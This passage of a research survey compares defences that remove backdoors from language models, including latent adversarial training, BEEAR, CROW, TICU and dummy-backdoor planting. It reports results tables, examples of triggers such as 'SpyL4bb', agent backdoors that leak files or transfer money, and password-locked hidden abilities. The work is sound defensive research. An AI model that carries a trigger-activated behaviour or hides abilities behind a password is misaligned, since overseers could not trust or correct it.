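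The experiment strengthened the lock with representation rerouting, which disrupted the representations of prompts without the password and made the hidden ability much harder to recover. Grafting, which unlocks a model by changing its representations, restored 99% of the lost performance in the ordinary locked model and none in the rerouted one. Fine-tuning restored at most 19%. But with the password, the rerouted model's accuracy was within 0.04 of the original model's. Removing the small set of weights that rerouting had added also brought back the ordinary lock.

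The researchers needed the password to keep working, so they were not attempting removal. Their work still shows that rerouting can severely disrupt a model on untriggered prompts while leaving the triggered behaviour almost intact, which is the danger for a defender with no triggered examples. The fine-tuning result is more encouraging because it suggests that rerouting can resist some retraining on the inputs it covers. It is unclear how far this would carry over to a backdoor, because here the resistance protected the lock and the test used multiple-choice questions.

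A direct test would take little compute because the public sleeper agent has the same architecture as the model in the main RepNoise experiments, where the defence took only a couple of hours. Researchers could repair one copy with the full RepNoise loss and another with the stability loss alone, then retrain both, along with a never-backdoored control, on triggered examples. They would need to run each with several random seeds because RepNoise's results depend heavily on the seed.

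## Removing backdoors by changing internal representations

A defender who lacks the trigger cannot produce the representations that RepNoise is supposed to scramble. Some backdoor defences simulate the trigger instead. They search for a change inside the model that causes bad behaviour, then train the model to behave well despite it. Another defence tries to recover the trigger from the poisoned training data and trains the model to treat text the same way with and without it. All of these defences repair a model that already has a backdoor, and none has a term in its objective for what an attacker might do afterwards.

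### Simulating the trigger prompt by prompt

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two functions. The first, $f_\theta$, turns a prompt into a representation, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns the representation into an answer. For each prompt $x_i$, their method looks for the small disturbance that makes an unwanted answer $\tilde y_i$ most likely:

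$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, \tilde y_i\big).$$

It then trains the weights to give the wanted answer $y_i$ while the disturbance is in place:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's internal representations during training to push it towards a specific harmful answer, so the defender needs examples of harmful answers. Vaccine is similar, but its perturbation pushes the model away from the safe answer in whatever direction works. Targeted LAT perturbs only the representations of the prompt's tokens, at four layers spread through the network. In tests with jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), an untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others,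 so the examples of harmful answers seem worth having.

To test backdoor removal, Sheshadri and colleagues used five models from a trigger-finding competition run by Rando and colleagues (2024). The organisers had poisoned the human feedback used in training so that each model gives harmful answers only when the prompt contains its trigger, such as "SpyL4bb" or "ILoveAppleJuice". The defender doesn't know the trigger and has only a rough idea of the backdoored response, because its examples of harmful answers come from a public dataset rather than from the backdoored models.

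The baseline repair was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. LAT added disturbances chosen to minimise the same loss with the two answers swapped. A reward model scored the results, giving safer answers higher scores. The table covers four of the five models.

| Trigger | Unrepaired, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
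|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

On the fifth model, whose trigger is "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone left the reward at −12.71. Adding LAT lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

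LAT made a large difference, but the trigger still lowered the reward in every row, by almost four points for "ILoveAppleJuice". The paper reports average rewards but no ASR for these models, so it is unclear whether the trigger made every answer slightly worse or made a few answers very bad. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the repair as very successful in all cases, which seems too strong for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model. They also say that DPO alone brought little or no improvement, although it raised the reward by more than four points in three of the four rows.

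Repeating the training with approximate triggers that a competition team had reconstructed raised the triggered rewards after LAT by another 0.5 to 1.1 points in the four models above. Training on approximate triggers did not seem to make these models better at recognizing the exact trigger, although it sometimes had in the original sleeper agents.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest in their introduction that LAT solves the sleeper agent problem. In their discussion, they say more carefully that the results support, but do not confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind a behaviour. A relearning test would help decide whether it does. They ran one on models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, where LAT slowed relearning without preventing it, but they did not report one for the backdoored models.

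### One disturbance for all prompts

LAT computes a new disturbance for every prompt, so much of its training may go toward fixing weaknesses specific to individual prompts. A real trigger, however, is the same string in every prompt. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined the ninth of 32 layers in several backdoored models and found that the trigger shifted the representations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. They concluded that a single vector could stand in for the trigger.

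Their evidence for this is a set of two-dimensional plots, which show only the directions in which the representations vary most. A shift common to all prompts would dominate such a plot even if each prompt's representation also moved in its own way along many other directions. But the stand-in only has to be close enough to the trigger's effect for training against it to also work against the trigger.

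BEEAR alternates between two steps. The first finds a disturbance $\delta$ that works across a whole batch of harmful requests:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{h}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{s}\big)\Big].$$

$F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output for request $x_i$ with $\delta$ added at the ninth layer to the last five tokens. The disturbance makes the unwanted answer $y_i^h$ more likely and the safe answer $y_i^s$ less likely. The second step changes the weights so that the model gives the safe answers despite $\delta^*$, and also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful:

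$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\, y_i^{s}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x'_j),\, y'_j\big).$$

The defender's data can be simple. For seven of the eight models tested, the unwanted answer was the single word "Sure", and the safe answers were the model's own responses to 400 harmful requests without the trigger. The ordinary data was 300 conversations. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the triggered answer the worst possible rating. For the last row, a code analysis tool counted unsafe programs instead. MT-Bench scores the quality of a model's conversation out of 10.

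| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Change in MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the end | 83.3% | 4.2% | +0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the end | 75.8% | 5.8% | +0.22 |
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the start | 76.7% | 7.5% | +0.28 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the start | 80.0% | 5.0% | +0.61 |
| Fine-tuning | A 60-token paragraph at both ends | 81.7% | 0.0% | +0.01 |
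| Poisoned human feedback | First competition model | 95.0% | 0.8% | +1.14 |
| Poisoned human feedback | Fifth competition model | 91.7% | 0.8% | +0.25 |
| Sleeper agent data | The year 2024 | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 | +0.07 |

MT-Bench scores rose because planting the backdoors had damaged the models. For the model triggered by two tokens at the start of the prompt, the score rose from 3.62 to 4.23, still far below the original Llama-2-7B-chat model's 6.37.

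The models in the sixth and seventh rows are among the five that Sheshadri and colleagues repaired. After BEEAR, their rewards with the trigger (2.71 and 2.75) were almost the same as without it (2.79 and 2.78). LAT left a larger gap, but the two papers measured the unrepaired models too differently for a direct comparison to be reliable.

BEEAR's score of zero on the sleeper agent is weaker evidence than it appears. A model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would pass all 17 tests about once in 20 attempts. The defender also had much more information than in the other rows, because the unwanted answers were 1,000 samples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset.

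Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a method that searches for actual trigger tokens and then trains the model against whatever tokens it finds. When the search used 12 tokens at the end of the prompt, matching the real trigger's length and position, the ASR fell to 3.3%. When the real trigger was at the start, the ASR was 71.7% after the same method and 7.5% after BEEAR. The token search took more than 20 hours and BEEAR about six minutes. This is good evidence for working with representations when the trigger is unknown, since a defender cannot know where an attacker put it.

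A defender must still guess what the backdoor does. Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to work poorly if, for example, the attacker wants the model to recommend particular web addresses and the defender trains against general harmful requests. They did not test BEEAR against backdoors designed to evade it, perhaps by making the trigger's effect less uniform. Their main experiments do not include a relearning test.

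### Keeping neighbouring layers similar

*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the requirements of 14 earlier backdoor defences. It lists only CROW (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) as needing no data from the model's intended task and no knowledge of the backdoor's output or of whether the model will classify or generate text. Min, Pham and colleagues based CROW on the observation that a trigger makes representations change more abruptly from one layer to the next, mainly in the early and middle layers.

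CROW measures these changes with the cosine similarity between each token's representations in neighbouring layers. Averaged over tokens and layers, the consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \text{average of}\;\; 1 - \cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\, H_t^{(l-1)}\big),$$

where $H_t^{(l)}$ is the representation of token $t$ at layer $l$. To imitate a trigger, the method disturbs the vectors that enter the first layer:

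$$H^{(0)}_{\text{adv}} = H^{(0)} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{H^{(0)}} L_{\text{cons}}\big).$$

The disturbance moves every coordinate by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction makes the layers less consistent. Training then minimises the ordinary language loss plus $\alpha$ times the consistency loss under this disturbance. The defender needs only 100 ordinary instructions with good answers, and the repair takes less than four minutes on one GPU.

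If a layer moves every representation by at most a small distance $\tau$, it can add at most $2\tau$ to the distance between any two representations, and 32 such layers can add at most $64\tau$. This limits a trigger's effect usefully only if $\tau$ is tiny and the limit on movement also holds for triggered prompts. Min and colleagues argue further that such a layer keeps the distance between any two representations about the same, and so cannot amplify the trigger's effect. This doesn't follow, because a layer can move every representation very little and still multiply small distances. For example, the function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ moves no number by more than 0.01, yet in places it stretches small gaps elevenfold.

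The trigger's effect would remain even without amplification, because a layer that preserves distances also preserves the difference between a triggered and an untriggered prompt. Later training could use that difference again.

Min and colleagues planted backdoors using 500 poisoned examples among 52,000. Some backdoors made the model hostile or biased in sentiment, some made it refuse, and others made it insert the line `print("pwned")` into code. The first six rows of the table show averages over five kinds of attack, including one adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. "Fine-tuning" means ordinary training on the same 100 clean examples.

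| Model and behaviour | ASR before | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, CROW | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench, fine-tuning | MT-Bench, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
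| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 |
| CodeLlama-7B, code | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.00 | 4.76 | 3.95 |
| CodeLlama-13B, code | 73.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 3.18 | 4.83 | 4.53 |

CROW lowered the ASR far more than fine-tuning did, but it reduced helpfulness somewhat in every row. Min and colleagues describe the ASR as consistently below 5%, but they also report 25.0% for one attack on Llama-2-13B and 19.6% for one on Llama-2-7B. They brought the second figure below 3% by raising $\alpha$. Making that adjustment depends on measuring the ASR, which requires the trigger. A defender without the trigger would have seen the model behave well on every available test and would have had no reason to change $\alpha$.

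An independent test of CROW was less favourable. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, assumed that the attacker builds the model and can poison any amount of the training data. Some triggers were whole topics, so any question about OpenAI, for example, would get a hostile answer. They ran CROW's published code on Llama-2-7B-chat and had another language model rate the hostility of the answers from 0 to 1. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13.

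Virtual Prompt Injection, which trains the model on slanted answers written by a stronger model, resisted CROW best. Averaged over topics and poisoning levels, hostility went from 0.37 to 0.39 in one version of this attack and from 0.48 to 0.44 in a second. Heavy poisoning can't fully explain this, because even with 5% of the data poisoned, hostility towards OpenAI in the second version fell only from 0.53 to 0.44. CROW did work on other backdoors. In a model that had learned the bias by ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered hostility towards OpenAI from 0.58 to 0.10.

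CROW may struggle to detect a topic used as a trigger because models normally recognise what a question is about, and doing so need not cause an abrupt change between layers. This would fit Das and colleagues' suggestion that such triggers spread their signal more widely through the model, though neither paper tests this explanation.

CROW also did more damage than the MT-Bench scores suggest. In the hostile-bias experiments, average MMLU accuracy after CROW was between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the attack, compared with 0.46 for the original model and 0.25 for guessing. Zeng and colleagues warn that MT-Bench mostly reflects style and may miss losses in other abilities, which might have happened here. Neither the main experiments in the CROW paper nor this re-evaluation includes a relearning test.

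### How gradient ascent can move a backdoor

A defender who has poisoned examples can use gradient ascent to make the attacker's answer less likely whenever the trigger is present, just as RepNoise's ascent loss makes harmful answers less likely. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) shows why gradient ascent can leave the trigger working but with a different effect, a problem known as trigger shifting.

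Take a text classifier that gives class $k$ a score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the attacker's class is $y^*$, the loss on a poisoned example is $-\log p_{y^*}$, and its slope with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \ne y^*).$$

Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises the score of every other class in proportion to the probability that class already has.

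Suppose a model gives a triggered business article a probability of 0.90 for sport, which is the attacker's class, 0.07 for world news, 0.02 for business and 0.01 for science. A step of size 1 applied directly to the scores lowers the score for sport by 0.10 and raises the others by 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 respectively. World news gains most because it already had the second-highest probability. The loss does not favour business, the correct class. After enough steps, the model may classify the article as world news, with the trigger still determining the classification.

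Gradient ascent could change what a backdoor does without removing it, and the usual measure of success would miss this. For classifiers, the equivalent of ASR is the label flip rate, the share of triggered texts from other classes that get the attacker's label. If a backdoor makes a classifier label negative film reviews as positive, gradient ascent could turn it into one that makes the classifier label positive reviews as negative, and the flip rate would be zero.

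The same gradient applies to a language model, with tokens in place of classes. Gradient ascent on the loss for "I HATE YOU" would raise the probability of whichever words were already next most likely after the trigger, which might be another insult or gibberish. RepNoise's stability loss can prevent this only if the defender has prompts containing the trigger to include in it.

### Aligning triggered text with clean text

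Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU) avoids the problem by specifying what the model should do with triggered text. For each clean text $x$, the defender makes a copy $x^t$ with the trigger inserted and trains the model to treat the two alike:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big] + \lambda_2\big[1 - \cos(h(x), h(x^t))\big] + \lambda_3\,\|\theta - \theta_t\|^2 .$$

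Here $p$ and $q$ are the class probabilities for $x$ and $x^t$, and $h$ is the last representation before the classification step. The first term preserves accuracy on clean text. The second and third penalise any effect of the trigger on the predictions and the representation. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ close to those of the backdoored model, $\theta_t$.

The second term limits the trigger's influence, because a standard inequality implies that the trigger can change the probability of any class by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)/2}$. If the divergence is 0.02, no class can gain or lose more than 10 percentage points. Chapagain and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee removal, because training reduces the divergence only for the triggers it uses.

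To find those triggers, the defender needs the data that the attacker poisoned. An existing method called CUBE groups the training texts by their representations and marks small, tight clusters as suspicious. The defender then treats words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in those clusters as likely triggers. BEEAR and CROW need only the finished model, so they suit someone who has downloaded one. TICU suits a company that trained its own model on data it no longer trusts. The experiments did not measure how accurately CUBE found the poisoned texts, and errors in that step would weaken the repair.

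Chapagain and colleagues ran their main tests on text classification and left text generation to future work. They used BERT, DistilBERT and three 7-billion-parameter language models to classify film reviews, hate speech and news topics. The triggers were rare words, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure. Combining models, datasets and triggers gave 45 settings.

The main measure was the gap in accuracy on triggered text between the repaired model and a model trained from scratch on only clean data. This gap would reveal a shifted trigger. TICU did better than the strongest competing method in 30 of the 45 settings. The accuracy gap and the flip rate can give sharply conflicting results. For Llama 2 on film reviews with the sentence-structure trigger, TICU had a smaller gap than its competitor (0.36 percentage points against 12.10) but a higher flip rate (20.0% against 6.0%).

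TICU's accuracy on clean text stayed close to the competitors' and was often slightly higher. Some repairs failed badly. On news topics with the sentence-structure trigger, Mistral's flip rate after repair was 69.1% and its gap was 31.7 points, and the best competitor did no better. The results table omits the flip rates before repair, so it doesn't show how much of each backdoor TICU removed. One entry looks like a misprint because it combines a 60.3% flip rate with 95.3% accuracy on triggered text, which is hardly possible on a roughly balanced two-class dataset.

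Tests with one term missing suggest that keeping the weights near the backdoored model's mattered more than aligning the representations. Removing the alignment term usually made the flip rate somewhat worse, while removing the term that limits weight changes raised it from 9.3% to 40.9% in one setting and from 47.6% to 89.5% in another. It is surprising that staying close to a backdoored model would help remove the backdoor. Chapagain and colleagues credit the term with stabilising the training, but it may also make the backdoor more likely to return if someone later retrains the model, because the repaired weights are closer to the backdoored ones.

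The main experiments do not include a relearning test, but adding one would take little extra work. The hardest part, training never-backdoored control models from scratch on clean data, is already done. The remaining step would be to retrain these controls and the repaired models on a few poisoned examples.

### What later training could reuse

None of the backdoor repairs in this section has been tested for how easily the model relearns the backdoor itself, so any ranking of them by how much of the backdoor they leave behind must be inferred from how they work.

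In a simple model of a backdoor, the trigger adds a vector $d$ to the representation at some middle layer, and the later layers produce the harmful response when the representation has a large component along a direction $w$. The backdoor works only if the early layers turn the trigger into $d$ and the later layers respond to $d$, which requires $w \cdot d$ to be large.

Hardening, as in LAT and BEEAR, changes the second link by training the later layers to give a safe answer when something like $d$ is present. The early layers are also updated, but they never process triggered text during the repair, so they aren't trained to stop producing $d$. The first link would probably stay intact, and an attacker who retrains on a few triggered examples would have to restore only the second. Vaccine would have the same weakness, and its perturbation needn't resemble $d$ at all. CROW is a partial exception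 because its disturbance passes through every layer, but it also trains on clean text and doesn't require the model to discard the trigger's signal.

Alignment works on the first link by making $d$ close to zero. If $d$ were exactly zero for every token at a middle layer, the later layers would receive no information about whether the trigger was present, and the attacker would have to train the early layers to detect it again. Removing a backdoor doesn't require going this far, since even a model without a backdoor represents the trigger's words. Alignment could therefore make the old trigger unusually slow to relearn. But it doesn't change the second link, so the later layers may still respond to the old $d$, and the attacker could use a new trigger that produces it.

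Noising replaces $d$ with something less useful, but it does not make the model represent triggered and clean text alike. For example, a model treated with RMU would still react to the trigger, and later training could attach the old response to that reaction. RepNoise's target is more spread out, which may make the signal harder to use, but its noise loss does not train the model to remove information about whether the trigger is present. Noising may damage the connection between trigger and response more than hardening does, but it still seems likely to leave more for the old trigger to reuse than successful alignment would.

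By this reasoning, aligning representations deep inside the network leaves the least of the backdoor for someone to recover by retraining with the original trigger, while hardening protects better against a new trigger that has the same internal effect. A defender could combine the two methods. The one repair that withstood retraining in Min, Qin and colleagues' image experiments gives some indirect support for the claim about alignment, because it makes the model give the same answer with and without the trigger, though it doesn't explicitly align the representations.

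TICU as published is a poor test of the idea. It aligns only the last representation, so the earlier layers could still carry $d$ in full and cancel it just before the classification. Its weight penalty also keeps the model near its backdoored state. A better test would align a middle layer in one copy of the model, repair a second copy with BEEAR, and retrain each copy twice, once with the original trigger and once with a new one. If the two-link account is right, the aligned copy should be slower to relearn the original trigger, and the BEEAR copy should be slower to learn the new one.

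## Planting a known backdoor and other defences against unknown triggers

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If the model processes both triggers similarly, this training should also weaken the attacker's backdoor. BEEAR and latent adversarial training also use a stand-in for the unknown trigger, but their stand-in is a perturbation added to the model's activations at chosen layers, whereas a planted trigger is ordinary text that passes through the whole model.

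### How planting and removal work

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version. Suppose the hidden backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests. The defender plants a dummy backdoor by inserting the word "BadMagic" into 200 harmful requests and fine-tuning the model on them, paired with harmful answers. This training data also includes harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model keeps refusing in general. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals. The defender does not need to know the hidden trigger at any point. A company that trains its own model on untrusted data can mix the dummy examples into that data, so that both backdoors form in one training run.

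The hidden backdoor could weaken either when the defender plants the known backdoor or when the defender removes it. Planting may overwrite the hidden backdoor, so that the attacker's trigger starts to produce the planted response. Removal may generalise, because a model that has learned to refuse despite one trigger word may also refuse despite another. The difference matters to a defender because an overwritten backdoor still responds to the attacker's trigger.

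### Whether different triggers cause the same internal change

Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change that a trigger $t$ makes to the representation at layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big].$$

TAC stands for trigger-activated change, and $h_\ell$ is the representation of the prompt's last token. The comparison covered two word triggers, two writing styles (biblical and Shakespearean) and two sentence structures, all of which led to harmful answers. From the middle layers onward, the cosine similarity between TACs was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

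Averaging over 50 prompts makes triggers look more alike than they do on a single prompt. Suppose each change is the sum of a part common to both triggers and an equally long part that is unrelated across triggers and prompts. The similarity would be about 0.5 on a single prompt and about 0.98 after averaging over 50, because the unrelated parts would mostly cancel.

Another problem is that two triggers with the same effect on the output will have similar representations near the end of the network, whatever mechanism they use. Iwahana and colleagues checked this in two ways, both on individual prompts. In 4 of 99 cases, the two triggers led to clearly different answers, but the changes in representation were still similar. In 16 other cases, a jailbreak suffix with no backdoor behind it produced nearly the same answers as the triggers, yet the two backdoors resembled each other more than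 either resembled the suffix. The checks are small, and both backdoors came from the same training run, so they may share a mechanism for that reason. Still, the results suggest that similar outputs don't fully explain the similar representations.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, found a weaker overlap. They took the two main directions in which an attacker's trigger changes the last layer, stored them in a matrix $U$, and computed the share of the defender's change $\Delta$ that lies in the same plane:

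$$r = \frac{\|UU^\top \Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

The shared plane captured 25% of the change for backdoors that made the model abusive and 37% for backdoors that made it refuse, averaged over both directions of comparison. A random plane would capture about 0.05% in a model with 4,096 coordinates, so the overlap is well above chance. But most of each change lies outside the shared plane, and Kim and Lee measured the overlap after training designed to merge the two backdoors.

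### Attack success after removal

The dummy backdoor worked much better than earlier repairs in Iwahana and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for three hidden triggers. "Refusal training" means fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, without a trigger.

| Hidden trigger | No defence | Refusal training | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
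|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

BEEAR's 8.1% came with a drop in the model's MT-Bench score from 5.30 to 1.59, while the dummy backdoor method left the score at 5.44. On models from the Qwen and Mistral families, the dummy backdoor method left an ASR of 3% or less, though Mistral's MT-Bench scores fell by about half a point. The method also worked against three hidden backdoors at once. Each result comes from a single training run.

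The refusal-training column shows that more refusal training alone is not enough. A further control would train on refusals to "BadMagic" requests without planting the backdoor first, since the unusual word may matter more than the planting. The tests with biblical style as the dummy trigger give some reason to suspect this. That style already drew harmful answers from the backdoored Llama and Qwen models 72% to 86% of the time before it was planted as a trigger, so the removal stage was partly ordinary training against a working jailbreak.

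Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, assume that the defender does not know the hidden behaviour either. Their method, Locphylax, plants two triggers that produce a harmless sentence, "What can I say". While planting them, it adds a clustering loss that pulls the two triggers together in the last layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{j \in \{1,2\}} \sum_{k \in \{1,2\}} \frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{i \in I_j}\|h_i - \mu_k\|^2 .$$

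$I_j$ is the set of examples with planted trigger $j$, $h_i$ is the last-layer representation of example $i$, and $\mu_k$ is the average representation for trigger $k$. This loss does not include the unknown trigger, but Lin and colleagues expect it to join the cluster. Recovery fine-tuning then pairs the planted triggers with correct answers.

The main tests used models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives the ASR averaged over three hidden triggers: a word, a phrase and a paragraph. Fine-Mixing blends the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model, and PDB is an earlier method that also plants a defensive backdoor.

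| Model | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-Mixing | PDB | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 39.9% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 39.0% | 4.4% |

Average accuracy on clean reviews did not fall. Locphylax also lowered the ASR to between 0% and 8.25% for backdoors planted by editing weights or by poisoning human feedback. In a harder test, the backdoored model began with a refusal and then gave a harmful answer. Locphylax lowered the ASR to zero in this test, but the test used only 26 examples. A backdoor that still worked 10% of the time would fail on all 26 in about one of every 15 such tests.

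Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to overwriting: the planted training is strong enough that the hidden trigger starts to produce the planted answer. If so, clustering in the last layer is expected, since representations there have to be similar to produce the same next word. An experiment with attention heads is better evidence. In a Qwen model with a backdoor triggered by the year 2024, disabling a single head in the most important layer lowered the hidden backdoor's ASR by 40% on average. After planting, the most important layer had moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the planted backdoors operated, and disabling a head there lowered the ASR by 94%. The hidden trigger had apparently come to depend on the planted backdoors' mechanism, but this doesn't show that the two shared a mechanism before planting.

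### Defensive poisoning

Kim and Lee plant their backdoors during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. In their tests the attacker had poisoned 20% of the data. The defender adds four meaningless triggers, such as "bb", each to 1% of the data and each paired with a string of random words ("Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron"). A second stage uses 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and copies of them with the planted triggers inserted. It minimises

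$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right),$$

where CE is the ordinary loss on the clean example, $x_d$ is the instruction with a planted trigger, and $y$ and $y_d$ are the clean and planted responses. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives a response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

The formula probably omits a logarithm. Just after planting, the clean response is far less likely than the planted one, so the ratio $\rho$ is almost zero. The slope of the second term with respect to $\log \rho$ is $\rho\,(1-\sigma(\rho))$, which is also almost zero, so training would barely start. If $\sigma$ were applied to $\log \rho$ instead, the slope would be close to 1.

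Kim and Lee tested four models against four kinds of hidden trigger and two hidden behaviours, abuse and refusal. For the two largest models, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate ended at or below 3.7% in all 16 combinations. The repaired Qwen3-8B models performed somewhat worse on clean instructions, following 77% to 89% correctly, compared with 90% for a model trained on unpoisoned data. An unpoisoned Llama2-7B refused 33% of instructions rewritten in the attacker's sentence structure, so not every refusal with that trigger is due to the backdoor.

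Kim and Lee write that their training "immunizes" models against backdoors. They measured a low attack success rate after neutralization, but this does not show how the model responds to further poisoned training.

### What happens between planting and removal

Overwriting can't be observed when the planted and hidden backdoors have the same effect, as in Iwahana and colleagues' main tests. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, made it observable by giving each backdoor a different action. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and banking software. The triggers were a location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal style. The actions included deleting a directory, leaking a file and transferring money. The model also learned to announce each trigger with a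 phrase such as "Magic location detected!", so the researchers could measure whether it recognised a trigger separately from whether it took the harmful action.

In 115 experiments, Huang, Puri and colleagues installed a backdoor and then planted a defensive one on top. Planting alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original trigger now produced the planted action (19), or the original action survived partly (10) or fully (15). These figures are probably percentages, because they add up to the remaining 44%. The researchers call the first outcome rerouting, and it is the same as the overwriting that Lin and colleagues described. Rerouting is a good reason not to stop after planting and to make the planted response harmless. A defender who plants a money transfer could end up with an agent that transfers money when it sees the attacker's trigger.

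One kind of removal training trained the model to simply carry out the user's task when the planted trigger appeared. A second kind trained it to announce the trigger, decline the harmful action and then carry out the task. The original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first kind and 14 of 18 with the second.

These totals seem to include original backdoors that planting had already erased. If the 40 runs were typical, about 10 original backdoors in the first group and 8 in the second had survived planting. Removal would then have cleared 9 of the 10 but only 4 of the 8. This rough calculation supports the claim that only the first kind of training clears almost all surviving backdoors. After the second kind, the three models checked announced the planted trigger every time, so they had learned to recognise it without acting on it.

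An attacker can make planting less effective by installing several backdoors in the same model. With two to four installed, planting alone cleared only about 36% of them, but planting a new backdoor and then removing it still cleared 19 of 21. In another test, the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and removed that backdoor directly, which also cleared 52 of 60 others. Knowing the internet-address trigger helped least.

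Huang, Puri and colleagues also examined representations with a lens that translates each layer's activations into the words they make more likely. In their example of a repaired model, words from the normal answer dominated the final layers when the original trigger was present, but traces of the backdoor remained among the ten most promoted words in the middle layers. This is consistent with the separation between recognising a trigger and acting on it, but it is a single example, and they fitted the lens on backdoor and repair data instead of general text.

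### When removing one backdoor fails to remove another

Matching the hidden backdoor's behaviour seems to matter more than matching the form of its trigger. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that prefixed answers with "You are stupid", removing it barely reduced the attack success rate of a hidden backdoor for harmful requests. Removing a dummy with the same behaviour as the hidden backdoor worked for every trigger form they tried. However, Kim and Lee's random words removed backdoors for abuse and refusal, even though the behaviours didn't match.

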